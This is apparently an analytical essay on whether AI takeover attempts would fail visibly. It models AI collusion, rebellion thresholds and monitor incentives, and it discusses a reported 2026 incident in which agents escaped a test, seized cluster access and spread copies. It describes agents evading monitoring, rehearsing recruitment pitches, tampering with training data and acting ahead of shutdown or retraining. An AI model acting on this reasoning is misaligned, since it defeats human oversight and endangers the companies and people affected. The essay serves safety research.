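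Christiano's two stable situations, in which AIs either all side with humans or all rebel, fit this pattern. Suppose a takeover attempt needs the support of 60 of 100 AIs, and each AI mainly wants to be on the winning side. The attempt succeeds if each AI expects 80 others to join and fails if each expects only 30.

This is why coup leaders often claim to have won before they have. In On the Media's *breaking news consumers handbook military coup edition*, Singh explains that such a claim can persuade commanders to support the plotters, who then actually gain control. In Spain in 1981, by contrast, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in military uniform to oppose a coup, and Singh credits the broadcast with defeating it.

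Visible early success could also stop self-interested AIs from reporting an attempt they would have reported if they expected it to fail. Suppose plotters show other AIs that they have taken over an important server, and this reduces each AI's chance of reporting from 1% to 0.1%. If 700 AIs know of the attempt and decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent rises from 0.09% to about 50%. This lowers the chance of exposure as much as if the company ignored nine in ten reports.

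Plotters might also exaggerate, and other AIs would have to decide whether to believe them. Singh points out that a general who publicly announces a coup risks his life, so people infer that he expects to win. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters had a newscaster read an anonymous statement, which was less convincing. An AI instance that expects to stop running within an hour may have little to lose by lying, so putting its name to a claim would add little credibility.

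A public betrayal can also make success look less likely. In July 1944, German officers plotting against Hitler initially persuaded others that the whole army supported them. After propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive, even some of the plot's supporters began to abandon it. A company that discovered an AI plot could similarly tell all its agents at once that it had the evidence and had shut down the leaders.

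Singh distinguishes public news, which everyone knows everyone else has heard, from news that spreads privately. A private report lets a company investigate before the plotters can react, but it does not discourage AIs that have not heard about it. A public report could start a wave of defections, but it also warns the plotters. The company might therefore do best to receive reports in private and announce them once it has secured the systems under attack.

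Coups give some reason to think that aims matter as well as expectations of success. Orbach objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and that ideology was decisive in some coups outside Singh's sample. In 1936, Japanese soldiers seized much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers seemed ready to support them. But the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt, and even the revolt's supporters could not openly defy someone they considered divine. An AI with a strong enough commitment to human oversight might similarly refuse to join an attempt that looked certain to succeed.

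### How AIs differ from human conspirators

Human conspirators usually have to recruit other people, each with a separate history. AIs that had stolen a model's weights could instead copy an instance that had already agreed to take part, along with its context. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* notes that such copying costs almost nothing. The copies would probably be less likely to report the plot than instances hearing about it for the first time, so the plot could grow without adding many independent chances of exposure. Each copy would still need computing power, though, and might behave differently as its work went on.

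Plotters with access to a model's weights could also rehearse their pitch on fresh instances that had no way to contact humans, and revise it until one agreed. Human plotters cannot test an offer on a colleague and then make the colleague forget it. This is speculative, and a pitch that worked in rehearsal might fail with an instance that could report the plot.

Leak rates from human conspiracies are difficult to apply to AIs because AIs act much faster. At the rate that Grimes derived from the NSA case, 700 people would have less than a 0.001% chance of exposing a secret in one day. But an AI agent can take thousands of actions in a day and may have many opportunities to report. A rate per decision would therefore be more useful than a rate per year, but nobody has measured one. Humans may also have much less time to act on a report, as in the mathematics experiment.

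One betrayal can do much more damage to a plot among AIs that share weights than to a plot among humans. If an instance reveals that it joined because of an aim it acquired in training, the company has reason to suspect every other instance of that model, whereas police cannot arrest everyone who had the same upbringing as a suspect. The company could then suspend every instance it controls, though copies on outside machines would keep running.

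The original version of Grimes's formula implied that a conspiracy's total chance of exposure could fall as its members died. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixes this mistake, since a death can prevent future leaks but cannot undo past ones. An AI instance's records can still incriminate it after it has stopped running, especially if the company has kept a complete transcript of what it did and why.

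Humans can also question many copies of a suspect. A company could restore an agent's saved state 500 times and interview each copy without telling it what the others had said. If each copy independently had a 1% chance of confessing, the company would get at least one confession more than 99% of the time. But 500 interviews might be no better than one if the model would never confess, or if it recognised that it was under investigation.

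Repeated questioning can produce false confessions too. If an innocent agent had a 0.1% chance of confessing in each interview, 500 interviews would produce at least one confession about 39% of the time. The company would need to look for details it could check, such as the location of a stolen password or a copy running on an outside machine.

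## Whether coordination trouble leads to failed attempts or to none

If AIs are likely to report one another, a takeover attempt that depends on their silence will probably fail. But misaligned AIs can work this out and may decide not to try. They could wait until they trust their allies, or until one AI is capable enough to act alone. Coordination trouble might therefore lead to clumsy attempts that fail visibly, or to no attempt until one is likely to succeed. Waiting would give humans more time to prepare, but they would lose the warning that a failed attempt would give them.

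### Which ability comes first

In 2020, some AI safety researchers expected no warning shot from deceptive AIs, because the most advanced systems would be alike enough to hold back and then turn on humans together. Others replied that AIs as a group would have to jump suddenly from barely being able to deceive anyone to being able to carry out a coordinated attack, which they thought as unlikely as a similar jump by a single AI.

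Even if AIs improve gradually, however, a takeover attempt could come without warning. Deceiving humans, taking over the world and judging whether a takeover would work are separate abilities. If AIs became good at deception and at judging their chances before they became good at takeover, they would hold back until they were likely to win. Similarly, sailors planning a mutiny keep quiet until morale is low enough and enough of them know that the others feel the same way, so the captain may notice nothing even as their anger steadily grows.

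The researchers who expected warnings accepted that a successful takeover might come without a failed attempt before it, but they thought AIs would give themselves away over smaller things. People often deceive each other for gains far smaller than ruling the world, and an AI might similarly trick a chief executive into handing over a company's money. The other side answered that the company would then shut the AI down, so a patient AI would not try this. It might try if it could get what it wanted before anyone noticed, or if the money could protect it from being shut down, for instance by paying for a copy in a country that would refuse to switch it off.

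One participant who expected warnings gave rough probabilities, assuming that progress was gradual and that nobody had solved the problem by the time AIs were capable of these acts: 90% for misconduct on the level of embezzlement, 60% for something like an AI secretly blowing up a building, and 20% for a failed attempt to take over the world. They gave the last figure mostly because they were unwilling to rule the possibility out. They excluded attempts thwarted by other AIs, because they thought humans would already have lost meaningful control in those cases. An attempt that humans stopped because a monitor reported it would presumably still count.

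The July 2026 attack suggests that current AIs are better at breaking into computers than at judging their situation. The agents spent days trying to fool a scorer that did not exist. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives another example in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*. On 19 July, a later group of agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster but was then so "loud" that it alerted the company's security staff, who quickly shut it down.

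These agents were not attempting a takeover, and they might have judged their chances better if they had thought about humans at all. But an AI that needs allies also has to judge whether they will reveal the plot, which is hard to practise. The most direct way to test a possible ally's loyalty is to tell it about the plot, and a single wrong choice could expose the plot. The experiments on reporting are little help in predicting who would report a plot, since the same model protested against cheating in one setting and protected a peer in another.

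### When an attempt is worth the risk

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, staying put at 20 and a failed attempt at 0. If s is its chance of success, an attempt is worth 100s, so it acts only if s is above 20%. In general, it acts if

s > (stay − fail)/(win − fail)

Suppose also that the attempt has a 50% chance of success if every AI that knows of it stays silent, and no chance if any of them talks. If the AI correctly estimates a 30% chance that they all stay silent, it expects a 15% chance of success and waits. If it wrongly estimates an 80% chance, it expects a 40% chance of success and acts, but the actual chance of failure is still 85%.

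| | Value of staying put | Silence: expected / true | Success: expected / true | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judges its allies correctly** | 20 | 30% / 30% | 15% / 15% | Waits |
| **Trusts them too much** | 20 | 80% / 30% | 40% / 15% | Acts, and fails 85% of the time |
| **Trusts them too little** | 20 | 30% / 80% | 15% / 40% | Waits, though acting would have been worth it |
| **Has little to lose** | 5 | 30% / 30% | 15% / 15% | Acts, and fails 85% of the time |
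| **Has loyal allies** | 20 | 80% / 80% | 40% / 40% | Acts, and fails 60% of the time |

Failed attempts can come from misjudged loyalty, from having little to lose, or from bad luck. Better judgement prevents only the attempts based on a mistake. In this example, an AI that judged its chances perfectly would still act on a 21% chance of success, and would usually fail. The argument that the first attempt will probably succeed therefore holds only if AIs are patient as well as good at judging their chances.

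An AI has more reason to wait if it expects a better opportunity later. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to it, a failed attempt 0, and never trying 20. If it has a 60% chance of later getting an opportunity that would succeed 90% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20 = 62, so it should act now only if its chance of success is above 62%. AIs that expect to become much more capable, or to meet more trustworthy allies, would pass up most of the risky opportunities they get.

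The number of AIs with an opportunity also matters, because the ones that act will tend to be the ones that overrate their chances. In the example, silence is 30% likely, but an AI acts only if it thinks the likelihood is above 40%. If 200 AIs each have an independent 1% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one acts is about 87%. If the 200 are copies that all make the same mistakes, the chance is only 1%, but then they all act. A varied population of AIs is therefore more likely to produce an early, isolated failure than a population of near-identical copies, which is more likely to produce a long quiet period.

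### AIs that cannot wait

Developers replace their models often, which gives a model less reason to wait for a better opportunity. If it will not be running next year, the value of staying put might fall from 62 to 20, or lower still if it expects its developer to retrain it with different aims. It might then make a desperate attempt that it knows will probably fail, such as seizing part of a company's computing power.

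Such an AI also has little time to find out which other AIs it can trust, so it is likely to act alone or with allies it barely knows. Coordination trouble would make its attempt more likely to fail but would not make the AI more willing to wait. The exception is an AI that can leave the takeover to its successor because it expects the successor to share its aims, perhaps because it is helping to train it.

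AIs are also much better at some things than at others. An AI might be able to break into almost any server but be bad at predicting how the people who run it will respond. It could then overestimate its chances even if it was cautious and patient.

A betrayal can trigger an attempt. Suppose the agent in the running example has copied some passwords but plans to wait months before using them, and then learns that the monitor has reported it. If it expects the company to shut it down, waiting gives it no chance of success, so even a 1% chance from acting now is better. This is another reason for a company to secure its systems before it reveals that it has a report.

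### How the timing of betrayal affects the damage

When somebody exposes an attempt matters more than how likely they are to expose it. Imagine two monitors that each have a 70% chance of exposing an agent. One usually reports as soon as it sees that the agent has copied passwords, and the other usually waits until the agent is running copies of itself on outside machines. Suppose the company puts the harm at 0 if it stops the attempt before any damage, 10 if it stops it after limited damage, and 1,000 if the agent has already gained a lasting foothold.

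| | Reports before any harm | Reports after limited harm | Reports after a foothold | Never reports | Average harm from exposed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Early monitor** | 60% | 8% | 2% | 30% | About 21 |
| **Late monitor** | 2% | 8% | 60% | 30% | About 601 |

The last column shows harm averaged over all attempts, leaving out the harm from unreported ones. Replacing the late monitor with the early one would reduce this average by more than 95%, although the two are equally likely to report.

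An AI might betray an attempt late because the plotters told it late, because it needed better evidence, or because it was waiting for a larger reward. If a company pays 8 for a report of copied passwords and 20 for a report of actual damage, a monitor does better on average by waiting if it has more than a 40% chance of still collecting the 20. A company could avoid this by paying the most for the earliest reports. Leniency for the first to confess has a similar effect.

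A failed attempt could do great harm before anyone stopped it. The July attack did no major damage to Hugging Face or its customers, but 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* points out that the harm might have been far greater if the agents had chosen a more important target with weaker security, such as a bank or hospital. Even great harm might not serve as a warning. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* suggests that people probably wouldn't recognise an AI-caused pandemic as one, since a designed pathogen might show no sign of its origin. People still dispute the origin of COVID-19. The company whose model helped design the pathogen might find the evidence in its records, but only if it ran the model itself.

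An attempt can also leave behind things that help the next one. In July, the agents left keys in a shared file store. 80,000 Hours says that other agents that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face found these keys during a separate test and used them to gain administrator access at OpenAI. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents passed their efforts on to two later generations. According to the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, Hugging Face described a "self-respawning fleet" spread over 11 machines, and had to wipe and rebuild one of its main clusters.

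Leftovers like these could lead an AI to act when it would otherwise have waited. In the worked example, the AI that judged its allies correctly waited because its chance of success was only 15%. It had a 30% chance that everyone would stay silent, and a 50% chance of success if they did. If keys stolen in an earlier failed attempt raised that 50% to 70%, its overall chance would rise to 21%, and it would act. After stopping an attempt, a company therefore needs to find out what the agents created or stole as well as which agents took part.

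### Cotra's view of the July attack

Cotra considers the July attack a major warning shot and possibly the last before it is too late. She has written that, compared with the cheating that was public six months earlier, it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover in the scale of the cooperation, the ambition of the agents' aims and their willingness to deceive.

Her main concern is a rogue deployment, in which agents run inside an AI company without any human knowing. This would be the kind of foothold that makes an attempt hardest to undo. She thinks agents will probably be able to set one up within six months, unless security improves dramatically. She is not predicting a takeover in that time. In her scenario, the hidden agents would bring each new model into the swarm as the company finished training it, while the company handed more and more of its work to AIs.

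On the Dwarkesh Podcast, she says that July "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get" because the agents had an unusual combination of traits: they were capable enough to carry out a long and sophisticated attack, but they made no effort to hide it from humans. She calls their lack of interest in humans one of the most comforting features of the incident, but thinks it was probably fragile. If the agents had read that people would check their work, instead of an automated scorer, she thinks they would probably have tried just as hard to fool people. They could have watched the company's internal messages for signs that anyone had noticed them, and told each other to keep quiet.

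Later agents may think about humans more, for example because companies train them on human judgements of their work. A rogue deployment that only diverted computing power or tampered with training data would also not need to attack an outside company, so outsiders might never hear of it. Investigators would have to rely on AIs to read the records, as they did in July. Cotra points out that these AIs already make so many careless mistakes that deliberate ones might not stand out.

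Cotra's scenario is less certain where it depends on recruitment. Each new model the hidden agents approached could report them, and the company would be training it with methods they might not control. She suggests that the agents could tamper with the model's training data to make it loyal. If they could not, keeping the deployment secret would become harder with every generation. Patel suggests that a wholly independent model might be more likely to report a conspiracy, which he considers a reason to have many different kinds of model.

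### Objections to reading July as a step towards takeover

Some critics think the attack reveals more about OpenAI than about its agents. Rao's *Walter Mitty effects in AI incident* describes a dispute between people who see the beginnings of a machine civilisation and security sceptics who see poorly isolated software, exposed credentials and excessive privileges. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, takes the sceptical side in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, where she says basic engineering would have prevented the incident. She thinks talk of autonomous AIs with their own intentions lets the company avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful.

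Negligence explains how the agents were able to do what they did, but not why hundreds of them worked together once they could, or why none is known to have told a human. Khlaaf's point is partly reassuring about whether failed attempts will give warnings, since better engineering would stop some attempts before they did any harm. But companies that only fix the security flaw may learn nothing about the agents.

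An unnamed reader challenges Cotra's conclusion more directly in a comment on the Redwood Research blog, although the comment was earlier and replied to someone else. The reader takes the attack seriously, and warns that an ordinary user, a legitimate task and one weakly enforced rule may be enough for an agent to do harm. But the reader says the evidence shows only an extreme pursuit of one goal in one test, not a lasting aim outside that test or a drive for power. The reader calls the path from chasing test scores to taking over the world "a coherent threat model" that the incident did not establish. The conditions were also unusual, because the models were running with reduced safeguards, as OpenAI confirms in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

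The investigation that Cotra worked on appeared after this comment and filled some of the gaps it identified, such as which models had taken part. The investigation did not find a lasting aim or a drive for power, so the objection still stands against the claim that July was more than halfway to a takeover. The objection is weaker against the claim that later incidents will be harder to see, because that depends on whether agents start to hide from humans, and they could do so just to protect a cheating scheme.

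Smaller incidents have come to light since the July attack, such as two agents weakening OpenAI's internal monitoring, which suggests that the attack was not the last warning of any kind. However, outsiders learned of the monitoring incident only because OpenAI told them, whereas Hugging Face discovered the July attack on its own.

### What people do with a warning

In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any clear AI disaster will almost certainly come from an AI far weaker than the ones they fear most. They write that "superintelligences don't give warning shots" because an AI able to kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that left people time to stop it. Such an AI would not need allies, so unreliable ones would not change this.

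They also expect people to learn the wrong lesson from a weaker AI's disaster. If a terrorist used AI to create a deadly disease, for instance, AI companies might say that the real danger was the wrong people having AI, and that they had to hurry to build an AI that could defend against pandemics. Similarly, if an AI monitor reported a takeover attempt, a company might conclude that its monitors had worked and that it could safely deploy more agents. That would be a mistake if the monitor had betrayed the other AIs only because the attempt looked likely to fail.

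A warning is most useful when people can find out what went wrong. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable causes, including damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and changed the spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI companies cannot trace and fix failures in this way. When a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without knowing what caused it.

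People may also fail to act on a warning they understand. COVID-19 drew the world's attention to the danger of pandemics, yet Yudkowsky and Soares note that governments still have not banned the riskiest research on making viruses deadlier. By contrast, after the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a minor AI disaster could lead to strong action against superintelligence, but only if people in government had prepared for it.

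The 2020 debate was partly about the same point. Those who doubted that warnings would help expected people to become only moderately more careful after anything short of a failed takeover, while the other side expected a large change. Reactions to the July attack are an early test, and opinions on it differ. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* says that society is still mostly not waking up to the danger, but expresses hope that the attack will make politicians take it seriously.

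Cotra worries that companies will respond by learning less. She has seen pressure to stop testing AIs' hacking abilities, which she thinks would only hide the problem. OpenAI also appears to have locked away the model behind most of the attack. Cotra would prefer researchers to study it under much tighter security. They could then rerun the attack under different conditions and see, for example, whether agents would report it if they had an easy way to do so.
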